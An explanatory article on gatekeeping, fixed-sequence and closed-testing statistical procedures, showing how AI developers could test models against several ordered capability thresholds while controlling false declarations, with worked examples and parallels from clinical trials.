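# Gatekeeping and fixed-sequence testing for ordered AI capability thresholds

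## Capability thresholds and the problem of many tests

Gatekeeping and fixed-sequence testing are statistical methods for running several tests in an order set in advance, where a later test goes ahead only if the earlier ones have succeeded. Statisticians use them mostly in clinical trials. A drug company may want to show in a single trial that a drug both slows a disease and prolongs life, and each extra claim adds another chance of a false positive. AI developers face a similar problem when they check new models against several capability thresholds. The checks are noisy, and with enough of them, at least one false alarm becomes likely.

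A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, or of effect on the world, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has six, a High and a Critical level in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches High, and already during development for one that reaches Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a comparable table, which includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research.

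OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example of what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that possibility was enough to require that work on Astra meet the strictest security standard, and many research workloads stayed on hold until they could meet it. The company also began to monitor all use of the model with tools, and it estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI declared the threshold crossed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. Two days later it released the model with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

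The evidence on Astra was strong, since the model had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. If the declaration had been false, OpenAI would have taken on much the same burden for no benefit. The opposite mistake, missing a real crossing, leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

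Neither company decides these questions by a formal statistical test. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores on automated evaluations suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. So the error rates below are those that a formal test would have, and nobody has stated the error rates of the companies' informal processes.

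### One threshold, one test

An invented ladder of thresholds makes the statistical terms concrete. Its scale is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. A model at 24 hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 24 hours, on a larger share of shorter tasks and on a smaller share of longer ones. The thresholds are 8, 24, 80 and 160 hours, or roughly one day, three days, two weeks and four weeks of full-time work.

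Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model has crossed the 8-hour threshold. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, is that the model is below that threshold. They give the model 20 tasks of 8 hours each, and it completes 15.

A model below the threshold might do that by luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. Under the null, the model hardest to tell from one that has crossed the threshold has an even chance on every task. Its results are like 20 tosses of a fair coin, which give 15 or more heads 2.1% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.021, which is often misread as the probability that the null is true. The evaluators compare it with alpha, the largest probability of a false declaration they will accept. If alpha is 0.05, the p-value is below it, so they reject the null and declare the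 threshold crossed. With 14 successes, the p-value would have been 0.058, and they would not have declared the threshold crossed.

Power is the probability that a test rejects a null that is false. If the model succeeds on 70% of 8-hour tasks, it is past the threshold, but it will score 15 or more out of 20 only 42% of the time, so the evaluators would miss it more often than not. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the null is true. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, or "endpoints", says that a test can fail to reject a null just because the sample was too small.

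### How false declarations add up

A test at 0.05 has a 95% chance of avoiding a false declaration when its null is true. If two such tests are independent, the chance that both avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For four tests it is 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of at least one false declaration. For ten tests the chance is 40%. In general, with *m* independent tests and every null true, it is

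1 − (1 − α)^*m*.

Six independent tests at the 5% level, one for each of OpenAI's thresholds, would give a 26.5% chance of at least one Type I error. The FDA does the same calculation with 0.025, its usual limit on the chance of wrongly finding a benefit, and gets about 7% for three endpoints and 22% for ten. It notes that correlation between endpoints may reduce this inflation. Developers also repeat their checks on later models, which creates more opportunities for error.

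These figures assume unrelated thresholds and a model right at the edge of each. Errors should accumulate less on the ladder, because a model just short of 8 hours will probably do badly on 160-hour tasks and has little chance of passing that test by luck. How much less depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Evaluators may not know that in advance, so they would like a guarantee that does not depend on it.

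The error rate to control is the familywise error rate, which *graphMTP* (Le, Yi and He, 2026), a paper on software for multiple testing, defines as the probability of rejecting at least one true null in a specified set. One false rejection counts as much as three. A procedure has strong control if it keeps this rate at or below alpha no matter which of the nulls are true. Weak control guarantees this only when all of them are true.

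The difference matters once a model has crossed any threshold. Suppose evaluators have four unrelated thresholds and first run one overall test, at 0.05, of the claim that the model has crossed none of them. If they reject that claim, they test each threshold separately, again at 0.05. When the model has crossed none, they stop after the overall test 95% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But if the model is far past the cybersecurity threshold and short of the other three, they will almost always reject the overall claim and then test three true nulls without correction, with a chance of up to 14.3% of at least one false declaration. Real models are likely to have crossed some thresholds and not others, so weak control is of little use here.

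### Bonferroni, Holm and the price of a smaller share

The simplest procedure with strong control is Bonferroni's, which divides alpha by the number of tests. With four thresholds, each test runs at 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05. The bound holds however the tests are related. The shares can also be unequal. Evaluators who care most about the 8-hour threshold could give it 0.02 and split the remaining 0.03 among the other three, as long as they fix the split before seeing results.

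Holm's procedure can reject more nulls than Bonferroni's at the same familywise error rate. Evaluators order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with α/*m*, as in Bonferroni's procedure. If it is at or below that threshold, they reject its null and compare the next p-value with α/(*m* − 1), then the next with α/(*m* − 2), and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and don't reject that null or any of the remaining ones.

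Suppose the p-values on the ladder are 0.004 at 8 hours, 0.014 at 24, 0.030 at 80 and 0.20 at 160. Bonferroni allows only the 8-hour declaration, because 0.014 is above 0.0125. Under Holm, 0.004 passes at 0.0125 and 0.014 then passes at 0.0167. The third p-value, 0.030, fails at 0.025, so testing ends with two declarations, at 8 and 24 hours.

Even with its larger cutoffs, Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false declaration at or below alpha. Suppose *k* of the nulls are true. Before its first false rejection, the procedure has rejected only false nulls, so at least *k* nulls remain and the cutoff is at most α/*k*. A false declaration therefore requires at least one of the *k* true nulls to have a p-value of α/*k* or less, and the chance of that is at most *k* times α/*k*, which is alpha. Like Bonferroni's, this argument needs no assumption about correlation.

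Holm still compares the smallest p-value with alpha/*m*, so the first declaration is no easier than under Bonferroni. A stricter cutoff reduces power. On the 20-task test, a cutoff of 0.0125 requires 16 successes instead of 15, which lowers the chance of detecting a model that succeeds on 70% of the tasks from 42% to 24%. Evaluators can restore power with a larger sample, as the FDA advises for trials that use a lower alpha. The table gives the approximate number of tasks per threshold needed for 80% power to detect the same model, if each test must pass at its Bonferroni share of alpha.

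| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false declaration if each test runs at 0.05 | Bonferroni share of alpha | Tasks needed per threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 37 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0125 | 57 |
| 6 | 26.5% | 0.0083 | 63 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 71 |

Going from one test to four adds 20 tasks per threshold. Someone has to write each task, and a skilled person may have to work through it to establish how long it takes. At the top threshold alone, where a task takes 160 hours, working through each of the 20 extra tasks once would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's working time.

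### Three senses of "ordered"

Bonferroni and Holm ignore how the thresholds are related, which can give odd results when the thresholds are ordered. If the p-value is 0.03 at 8 hours, 0.01 at 24 hours, and large at the other two thresholds, Holm's procedure declares the 24-hour threshold crossed but not the 8-hour one. Evaluators can add the missing declaration themselves, since a model that has passed 24 hours has also passed 8, but they could have used that knowledge when they designed the tests.

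Some designs do not require dividing alpha. Huque and Röhmel (2010), in *Multiplicity Problems in Clinical Trials*, review ten rules for deciding that a trial has succeeded and find that three require no correction. One applies when the trial has a single main endpoint, and another when all of its main endpoints must succeed. The third is a hierarchy, in which researchers test endpoints in a set order and go on to the next only if every earlier one was significant. Whether AI evaluators can build a sensible hierarchy depends on what it means for thresholds to be "ordered", a word with three senses that are easily confused.

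Thresholds may be logically nested. A model below the 8-hour threshold is, by definition, also below the 24-, 80- and 160-hour thresholds, so each null hypothesis implies the one for the next higher threshold.

Thresholds may also be ordered by difficulty in practice. Evaluators might expect a model to pass a written test on laboratory problems before it can guide a novice through the real procedure. They might be right about every model so far, but the definitions don't rule out an exception. Cancer trials often rely on this kind of order. The FDA notes that some use the time until the disease progresses as their main endpoint and put overall survival second, because an effect on progression tends to be easier to show and to appear earlier.

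Finally, thresholds may be ordered only by priority, according to which question someone has decided matters most. Le and colleagues describe the order of tests in a trial as encoding priorities among clinical claims. Similarly, OpenAI puts biological evaluations ahead of chemical ones because it judges that biological threats could be more severe. This ranking is based on potential harm, and a model that cannot help with a pathogen may still be able to help with a nerve agent.

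## Why tests in a fixed order can each use the full error budget

The hierarchy that Huque and Röhmel describe is a fixed-sequence test. Evaluators write down an order for their null hypotheses before they see any results, then test the first at the full alpha, say 0.05. If they reject it, they test the second at 0.05 as well, and they continue down the list until they fail to reject one. They then stop and make no declaration about that threshold or any later one, however small the remaining p-values are.

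Suppose the p-values for the four thresholds are 0.01 at 8 hours, 0.03 at 24, 0.04 at 80 and 0.20 at 160. Evaluators who start at the lowest threshold and test each one at 0.05 declare the 8-, 24- and 80-hour thresholds crossed, then stop at 160 hours because 0.20 is above 0.05. With Bonferroni's procedure, the cutoff is 0.0125 for every test, so they can declare only the 8-hour threshold crossed. Holm's procedure gives the same result, because the second-smallest p-value is 0.03 and would have to be at or below 0.0167.

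The fixed sequence also needs fewer tasks. Since each test runs at 0.05, 37 tasks per threshold give 80% power at any step the evaluators reach, compared with 57 under Bonferroni. However, once a result is not significant, the evaluators cannot declare any later result significant.

### The proof

Four independent tests at 0.05 have an 18.5% chance of at least one false declaration when every null is true, so it may seem surprising that putting them in order brings the chance back to 5%. Grandhi, Guo and Romano (2016), in *Control of Directional Errors in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, prove it in a few lines. Take any model and go down the list to the first null that is true of it. Call this null H_f. Every null before H_f is false, so the evaluators make no error by rejecting those. They cannot reach any null after H_f until they have rejected H_f itself. A false declaration anywhere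 on the list therefore requires them to reject H_f, and

P(any false declaration) ≤ P(reject H_f) ≤ α.

If no null on the list is true, there is nothing to declare falsely.

A model whose true level is 30 hours has crossed the 8- and 24-hour thresholds, so H_f is the null at 80 hours. The evaluators can make a false declaration at 160 hours only after making one at 80. The 80-hour test has at most a 5% chance of producing a false declaration, so the chance of any false declaration across all the thresholds is also at most 5%. For a model at 5 hours, the 8-hour test limits the chance of error in the same way. The argument holds whichever nulls are true, so the procedure has strong control.

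Evaluators move from one test to the next only after a rejection. If every rejection so far was correct, they still have their whole error budget. If one was false, further false rejections can't raise the familywise error rate, because it is the probability of making at least one.

The guarantee limits the chance of making any false declaration, but not how many could follow the first. If the four tests always gave the same result, a model short of 8 hours could have a 5% chance of false declarations at all four thresholds.

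### What the proof requires

The evaluators have to fix the order before they see the results. Suppose they instead sort four independent p-values and put the smallest first. If all four nulls are true, the first test on their list succeeds whenever any of the four would, and the chance of a false declaration is back at 18.5%.

Evaluators also have to stop at the first test that fails to reject its null hypothesis. Suppose two thresholds are unrelated, a model is right at the edge of both, and the tests are independent, each at the 5% level. If evaluators run the second test even when the first fails to reject, their overall chance of a false declaration is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. Continuing is most tempting when the second p-value is very small, but the rule has no exception for that case.

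Finally, each test has to be valid on its own, meaning it rejects a true null with probability at most alpha. A test can lose this property if evaluators check results as they come in and stop once the p-value falls below 0.05. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, show how much stricter the cutoff must be to allow for such checks. They reanalysed 31 sets of measurements on whether tuberculosis drugs damage chromosomes. An analyst who checks after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 31 sets needs a cutoff of about 0.007 at each check to keep one test's error rate at 0.05. Checking early still saved data, because the analyst needed an average of 18.9 sets rather than 31 to reach a decision on every hypothesis.

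A test can also control its error rate but test the wrong null. Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, found this problem in trials that look for the lowest effective dose of a drug. Some established methods test the null that the placebo and all the doses have the same effect. Suppose a low dose works extremely well and a high dose does not work at all. One of these methods assumes that the effect never falls as the dose rises, so it averages the two doses. It will almost certainly reject the null of equal effects, and researchers who read that as evidence for the high dose will declare a useless dose effective. The method's error rate does not include this mistake, because the effects really were unequal and rejecting the null was correct.

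Evaluators would repeat this mistake if they scored 8-hour and 24-hour tasks together and took a high combined score as proof that the model had crossed the 24-hour threshold. The null hypothesis for a threshold has to include every model below it, even one that is excellent at everything easier. Hsu and Berger built a stepwise method from nulls of this kind. In simulations of four dose-response patterns, with 10,000 data sets for each, it was the only one of five methods that controlled its error rate in all four patterns.

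The proof also assumes that only a true null can lead to an error. Suppose evaluators compare a new model with its predecessor on four skills, test each skill for a difference in either direction, and then say which model is better at it. If the two models differ on a skill, the null is false, but the evaluators can still name the wrong model as better. The chance of this is at most α/2 for each false null, but it can happen before the evaluators reach the first true null. Grandhi and colleagues put an upper bound of (*n* + 1)α/2 on the total error rate for *n* tests, which is 12.5% for four tests at α = 0.05.

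Halving the cutoff at each step, from 0.05 to 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625, brings the error rate back to alpha whatever the dependence between tests. There is also a proof that raising any one of these cutoffs, with the others fixed, breaks the guarantee. If the test results are independent and come from a well-behaved family of distributions such as the normal, every test can use the full alpha again. The ladder avoids the problem because its tests are one-sided, so a significant result can only lead to the conclusion that the model has crossed a threshold.

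### What the proof does not require

The proof holds however the test results are related, even if they come from the same tasks or rise and fall together. This matters for AI evaluations, where the same model, the same surrounding software and often the same graders produce all the results, and nobody knows the correlations well.

The error rate can also be well below alpha, because the evaluators may stop before they reach a true null. For example, a model that succeeds on 70% of 8-hour tasks passes the 20-task test only 42% of the time. If that model is below the 24-hour threshold and the tests are independent, the chance of a false declaration is at most 0.42 × 0.05, or 2.1%.

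The proof also holds when the nulls are not nested. For example, evaluators could test for help with biological weapons first and help with chemical weapons second, simply because they consider the first more important.

A bad order reduces power but does not change the familywise error rate, so the evaluators don't have to be right about which threshold is easier. Suppose they put a written test on laboratory problems before a test of guiding a novice because they expect the written test to be easier. If a model can guide the novice but falls short of the threshold on the written test, they will probably stop at the first step and miss a real ability, but they will not have made a false declaration.

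The standard reference for the method is a 1995 paper by Maurer, Hothorn and Lehmacher on drug trials with hypotheses ordered in advance. A trial of several doses usually starts with the highest dose and works down, because researchers expect higher doses to have larger effects. *Sequential and Multiple Dose-Response Analysis* describes the same method and says researchers can drop that expectation, because the method works with any order set beforehand. It advises those who do so to change the individual tests, because tests for a trend across doses, unlike direct comparisons of two groups, depend on the effect rising with the dose.

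### Closed testing

The proof works for any order, so it does not determine which order to use. For nested thresholds, the order follows from logic, as can be shown with a more general method, closed testing. Finner and Strassburger (2002), in *The Partitioning Principle*, trace the first explicit statement of closed testing to a 1976 paper by Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel, though they find closely related ideas in Ronald Fisher's work from 1935.

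The intersection of several nulls is the claim that all of them are true. In closed testing, evaluators choose a test at level alpha for each null and for each intersection. They reject a null only if its own test and the tests of every intersection that includes it are all significant.

Evaluators might test two unrelated thresholds, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. The null hypotheses are "below the biology threshold" and "below the cybersecurity threshold", and their intersection is "below both". To declare the cybersecurity threshold crossed, the evaluators must reject "below the cybersecurity threshold" and "below both", each at the 0.05 level. They can use any valid test of "below both". A simple choice is the Bonferroni test, which rejects "below both" if either p-value is at most 0.025.

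With p-values of 0.02 for biology and 0.04 for cybersecurity, the evaluators reject "below both" because 0.02 is under 0.025. Each p-value is also under 0.05, so they declare both thresholds crossed. With 0.03 and 0.04, they cannot reject "below both", so they declare neither threshold crossed. Holm's procedure gives the same answers because it is equivalent to closed testing in which evaluators test every intersection by Bonferroni's method with equal shares.

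The proof that closed testing controls the familywise error rate resembles the one for the fixed sequence. Let T be the intersection of all the nulls that are true of a given model. T is also true, because every null in it is true. T includes every true null, so the evaluators cannot reject any of them without also rejecting T. They test T at level alpha, so they reject it with probability at most alpha. As in the fixed sequence, any false declaration requires this one error, so the familywise error rate is at most alpha regardless of how the tests depend on one another. The evaluators have to test every intersection because they do not know which one is T.

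With *m* unrelated nulls, that can mean testing 2^*m* − 1 combinations, counting each null by itself. Four nulls give 15 combinations, six give 63 and ten give 1,023. Goeman and Solari (2010) point out in *The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control* that evaluators can often skip most of these tests by starting with the intersection of all the nulls and testing a smaller combination only after rejecting every larger one that includes it.

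### Nested thresholds

On the ladder, the 15 combinations reduce to the four original nulls, because each combination is equivalent to the null for its lowest threshold. For example, "below 8 hours and below 24 hours" is the same claim as "below 8 hours". Eight of the combinations include the 8-hour null, so they amount to "below 8 hours". Of the remaining seven, four amount to "below 24 hours", two to "below 80 hours" and one to "below 160 hours".

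To reject the 24-hour null, the evaluators must therefore reject both "below 8 hours" and "below 24 hours", each at 0.05. To reject the 80-hour null, they must reject all of the first three nulls. This is the fixed-sequence test, and the evaluators did not have to choose the order. It starts with the most restrictive null, "below 8 hours", because that null implies all the others.

Hsu and Berger make the same argument for nested nulls in general, and credit Maurer and colleagues with extending the closed-testing proof to nulls that are not nested. One way to see the extension is to test each intersection by testing its earliest member in the order. This test is valid because the intersection can be true only if that member is true. To reject the third null, the evaluators need to reject every intersection that includes it. The earliest member of such an intersection can be the first, second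 or third null, so they must reject all three.

Closed testing also prevents an odd result that Holm's procedure can give on a ladder, where it declares the 24-hour threshold crossed but not the 8-hour one. With the same p-values, 0.03 and 0.01, the fixed sequence declares both crossed. Finner and Strassburger call a procedure coherent if, whenever it rejects a null, it also rejects every null that implies it. Evaluators can make any incoherent procedure coherent by adding the missing rejections. This does not raise the familywise error rate, because if an added declaration at 8 hours is false, the model is below 8 hours and the original declaration at 24 hours was already false.

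Drug regulators have relied on this reasoning for years. Dmitrienko and Tamhane's *Gatekeeping Procedures in Clinical Trials* gives the example of a new insulin formulation. Researchers first test whether it is non-inferior to the standard one (not worse by more than an agreed margin), and then whether it is superior. The nulls are nested, since a formulation that is worse by more than the margin is not better, so both tests can run at the full alpha. The European Medicines Agency's *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000), a guideline since superseded by the agency, required no correction for this pair of tests. Yee's *From Non-Inferiority to Superiority* quotes the guideline's explanation that the two tests amount to "a simple closed test procedure".

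### One measurement and one lower bound

So far the evaluators have used separate tasks for each threshold, so the p-values could be in any order. They could instead run the model on tasks of many lengths, estimate its time horizon (its place on the ladder's scale), and use that single estimate to test every threshold.

Suppose the estimate is 27 hours, with a standard error of 0.4 on the natural-log scale. The standard error measures the typical size of the random error in the estimate, and this value is invented for the example. If the error has a normal distribution on the log scale, the estimate lands more than 1.645 standard errors above the true value only 5% of the time. Subtracting that margin gives a 95% lower confidence bound:

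ln 27 − 1.645 × 0.4 = 3.296 − 0.658 = 2.638, and e^2.638 ≈ 14 hours.

In repeated evaluations, a bound calculated this way would be above the model's true time horizon at most 5% of the time. Of the four thresholds, only 8 hours is below 14 hours, so the evaluators declare only that one crossed. They would reach the same decision by testing each null separately with the same estimate, as the table shows.

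| Threshold | Distance of the estimate above the threshold, in standard errors | p-value | Declared crossed at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.04 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 24 hours | 0.29 | 0.38 | No |
| 80 hours | −2.72 | 0.997 | No |
| 160 hours | −4.45 | more than 0.999 | No |

The two approaches agree because they involve the same calculation. A test at 0.05 rejects the null for a threshold when the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above it, which is true of exactly the thresholds at or below the bound. A false declaration can happen only if the bound is above the true time horizon, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many thresholds there are. Evaluators could add thresholds at 10 and 12 hours, or at every minute, without using more of the error budget.

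They could choose the thresholds after seeing the estimate. This does not contradict the rule about fixing the order in advance, because with a single estimate the p-value always rises with the threshold, so there is only one possible order and nobody can rearrange the tests to get a better result. Stopping at the first failure doesn't lose any results either, since no higher threshold could have passed. An upper confidence bound from the same data would instead show which thresholds the model has not crossed.

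The estimate of 27 hours is above the 24-hour threshold, but the evaluators can't declare that threshold crossed, because a model right at 24 hours would produce an estimate of 27 or more 38% of the time. With this standard error, they would need an estimate of about 46 hours, or about 59 if they had needlessly divided alpha by four. To declare the threshold crossed with an estimate of 27, they would have to reduce the standard error from 0.4 to about 0.07. That would take roughly 31 times as many tasks, if the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

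Hsu and Berger extend the link between tests and confidence bounds to cases with no single underlying measurement. At each step of their method, researchers calculate an ordinary 95% bound for the claim they are testing. If the bound supports the claim, they assert the claim and go on to the next one. If it does not, they report the bound and stop. All of their assertions, including that last bound, are true together at least 95% of the time.

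Their proof groups the possible states of the world by the first claim that is false. The true state can be in only one group, so only the bound for that step has to hold. The first false claim has the same role here as the first true null in the proof of the fixed-sequence test. The argument requires neither closed testing nor any assumption about how the results are related.

Hsu and Berger apply the method to data on nine doses of a drug and a placebo, with six subjects in each group. A dose counts as effective if it improves the average response by more than 7 points over the placebo. They start at the highest dose, 4.5 mg/kg, and find every dose down to 2.0 mg/kg effective. The next dose, 1.5 mg/kg, does not meet this standard, though they report that it improves the response by at least 0.4 points. Dunnett's method, a standard way of comparing several treatments with one control, corrects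 for all nine comparisons at once. With that method, only doses of 2.5 mg/kg and above are found effective in the same data.

The comparison depends on the effect rising with the dose, as it mostly does in those data. If a middle dose worked and the highest did not, the stepwise method would usually stop at the first test and find nothing, while Dunnett's method could still detect the middle dose's effect. Hsu and Berger advise against using their stepwise method when researchers suspect such a pattern, though it would still control the error rate.

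### When two tests can share a place

A fixed sequence tests the nulls one at a time, and the guarantee can fail if two of them have the same position in the order. Dmitrienko and Tamhane show this by adding a third test to the insulin trial. After showing that the new formulation is non-inferior, researchers test two nulls, each at the full alpha. One null is that the new formulation is no better than the standard one, and the other is that a combination of the two formulations is worse than the standard one by at least some margin.

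Suppose both of these nulls are true, because the new formulation is exactly as good as the standard one and the combination is too weak. If the margin in the first test is wide, the researchers will almost always pass that test. They then run two tests of true nulls, each at 0.05, so their chance of a false declaration can be as high as 10%. The proof fails because there is no longer a single first true null.

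Rosenbaum (2008), in *Testing hypotheses in order*, identified cases in which several nulls can safely share a place in the order. As Bartroff and Song restate his condition, researchers sort the nulls into ordered groups and test a group only after rejecting every null in the earlier groups. They can test every null at the full alpha if, whenever all the nulls in the earlier groups are false, at most one null in the next group is true. The earlier proof then works almost unchanged, because the first group that contains a true null contains exactly one, and the researchers cannot make a false declaration without rejecting that null.

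Rosenbaum's example used the same chromosome data that Bartroff and Song later reanalysed. The original researchers had counted chromosome aberrations in 36 patients before and after treatment for tuberculosis, and in 36 healthy people. Rosenbaum first tested the null that the average count after treatment was no higher than the midpoint of the other two averages. After rejecting it, he tested two more nulls together: that the average after treatment was no higher than before treatment, and that it was no higher than in healthy people. If both were true, the average after treatment would also be no higher than the midpoint, so the first null would be true as well. If the first null was false, then, at most one of them could be true, and he could test each at 0.05. Further tests of the same kind led him to conclude that the treated group was further from both comparison groups than those groups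 were from each other.

AI evaluators could use the same idea. Suppose they score a model's help with biological and chemical weapons on a common scale, with the same threshold for each. They could first test whether the average of the model's two true scores is above the threshold. If it is, the model cannot be below the threshold in both areas, so they could then test each area at the full alpha. However, the first test could fail when a model is strong in one area and very weak in the other.

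Bartroff and Song show that closed testing is another case of Rosenbaum's rule. The evaluators group the intersections by size, with the largest first. If two different intersections of the same size were both true, their combined intersection would also be true, and because it is larger, it would belong to an earlier group. So once the evaluators have correctly rejected every intersection in the earlier groups, at most one in the next group can be true.

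### The sequential rejection principle

All of these methods reject null hypotheses in steps, and earlier rejections make later ones easier. Holm described his method this way in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979). Goeman and Solari showed that two conditions together guarantee strong control for any such procedure, a result they called the sequential rejection principle.

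Goeman and Solari call the first condition monotonicity. Rejecting more nulls must never make it harder to reject one that remains. This must hold for any two sets of rejected nulls when one contains the other, not only for the sets along the path that the evaluators happen to take. They give an example of a procedure that fails to control its error rate because it satisfies only the weaker version.

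The single-step condition applies when the evaluators have rejected every false null and no true one. The chance that they reject any true null in the next step must then be at most alpha.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the evaluators would reject no true null in the critical situation, where all the false nulls have already been rejected. This holds with probability at least 1 − α. Before their first false rejection, the evaluators have rejected only false nulls, and perhaps not all of them. By monotonicity, a true null that survives after all the false nulls are rejected must also survive when fewer of them have been rejected. The evaluators therefore never reject a true null.

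The fixed-sequence test meets both conditions. The cutoff for a null is 0.05 if the evaluators have rejected everything before it, and zero otherwise, so further rejections can only raise it. In the critical situation, the first true null has a cutoff of 0.05 and every later one has a cutoff of zero, because the first has not been rejected. Holm's procedure also meets both conditions. Its cutoff rises as the number of remaining nulls falls, and in the critical situation with *k* true nulls, each has a cutoff of α/*k*, so the cutoffs add up to α.

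We can also use the principle to identify procedures that don't work. For example, an overall test followed by uncorrected tests of each threshold has only weak control. It fails the single-step condition because, in the critical situation, all the remaining true nulls have a cutoff of 0.05 at once.

Goeman and Solari use the principle to explain how closed testing differs from methods like Holm's. Both must keep the sum of the cutoffs for the true nulls at or below alpha. Holm's procedure keeps each cutoff small. In closed testing, as in a fixed sequence, at most one true null has a cutoff above zero at any time before the evaluators' first error, so that null can have all of alpha. Graphical procedures can combine the two approaches by dividing alpha among several nulls and passing on a null's share once the evaluators reject it.

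## Showing that a threshold is crossed and showing that it is not

The tests described so far are rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold but not that it hasn't. Their null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, and evaluators may fail to reject it only because they ran too few tasks. To show that a model has not crossed a threshold, evaluators need a rule-out test, in which the null hypothesis is that the model has reached the threshold, and they have to reject it.

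Anthropic uses the same terms in its 2025 system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the evaluations in it are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run because they typically involve trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

### The order reverses

On the 20-task test at 8 hours, the rule-out null is that the model's time horizon is at least 8 hours. A model with a time horizon of exactly 8 hours completes 5 or fewer of the tasks only 2.1% of the time, so evaluators can rule out that the threshold is crossed if they see 5 or fewer successes. They can declare it crossed if they see 15 or more. Between 6 and 14, they can't conclude either. A model that succeeds on only 30% of the tasks is below the threshold, but evaluators can show this only 42% of the time.

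With several thresholds, the rule-out nulls are nested in the opposite direction from the rule-in nulls. A model that has reached 160 hours has also reached 80, 24 and 8 hours, so the null "at least 160 hours" implies the other three. Closed testing therefore starts at the highest threshold for rule-out tests and at the lowest for rule-in tests. To rule thresholds out, evaluators test "at least 160 hours" at the 0.05 level, move down to "at least 80 hours" if they reject it, and continue until they fail to reject a null.

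The estimate of 27 hours, with a standard error of 0.4 on the log scale, gave a lower bound of 14 hours. The 95% upper bound comes from adding the same margin instead of subtracting it:

ln 27 + 1.645 × 0.4 = 3.296 + 0.658 = 3.954, and e^3.954 ≈ 52 hours.

The 80- and 160-hour thresholds are above the upper bound, so the evaluators rule them out. The 8-hour threshold is below the lower bound, so the model has crossed it. The 24-hour threshold is between the two bounds and stays undecided.

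| Threshold | p-value for "below the threshold" | p-value for "at least the threshold" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.001 | 0.999 | Crossed |
| 24 hours | 0.38 | 0.62 | Undecided |
| 80 hours | 0.997 | 0.003 | Not crossed |
| 160 hours | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 | Not crossed |

The lower bound is too high at most 5% of the time, and the upper bound is too low at most 5% of the time, so the chance that the evaluators make any false statement is at most 10%. To keep the total to 5%, they can allow 2.5% for each bound. The bounds are then 12 and 59 hours, and the conclusions don't change.

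The true error rate on this ladder is closer to 5% than to 10%. If a model's true level is exactly 80 hours, the evaluators will wrongly rule out the 80-hour threshold 5% of the time. To wrongly declare the 160-hour threshold crossed, they would need an estimate of about 309 hours, which has a probability of 0.04%. The total error rate approaches 10% only when thresholds lie just above and just below the model's true level.

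### Safe doses

Toxicologists choose between the same two nulls when they look for the highest safe dose of a substance. Hsu and Berger criticise the common practice of testing the null that a dose has no effect and taking a large p-value as evidence of safety. Almost anything can look safe in a small, careless experiment, which will probably find no effect, while a trivial effect can make a substance look dangerous if the experiment is large and careful.

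In 2001, Tamhane and colleagues published stepwise tests for finding the "maximum safe dose". The null hypothesis for each dose is that it changes the average response by at least an agreed margin, so rejecting the null shows that the dose is safe by that standard. Researchers test each dose at the full alpha, starting with the lowest, and stop at the first dose that they cannot show to be safe.

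Hsu and Berger apply their method to a study of the growth hormone given to dairy cows. Scientists at the FDA had concluded that the hormone posed no increased risk to consumers, partly because several experiments had found no significant effects. One experiment compared the spleen weights of rats fed three doses of a related hormone with those of rats given saline. The stepwise method shows that all three doses changed the average weight by no more than about 20 units. Dunnett's stricter method cannot exclude a change of 29. With a margin of 25, only the stepwise method shows that the doses are safe. That margin was only an illustration, because the original paper gave none. Both methods would have succeeded with a margin of 30.

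In the first step of the method, researchers give one group a treatment known to have an effect, and they go on to test whether the doses are safe only if the experiment detects that effect. AI evaluators could do the same by first giving their tasks to a model known to have the ability. If that model fails, the tasks cannot show that a new model lacks the ability.

### Scores that understate a model

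A model can score badly because of weak prompts, missing tools or a refusal to answer. In a rule-in test, this may cause evaluators to miss a crossing, but it does not make them falsely declare one. In a rule-out test, it means the false-declaration rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within its limit. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 80 hours, but poor prompting halves the measured figure. With a standard error of 0.4, evaluators will wrongly rule out the 80-hour threshold 54% of the time instead of 5%. Running more tasks makes this worse, because the upper bound moves closer to the wrong number. With a standard error of 0.2, they would make the mistake 97% of the time.

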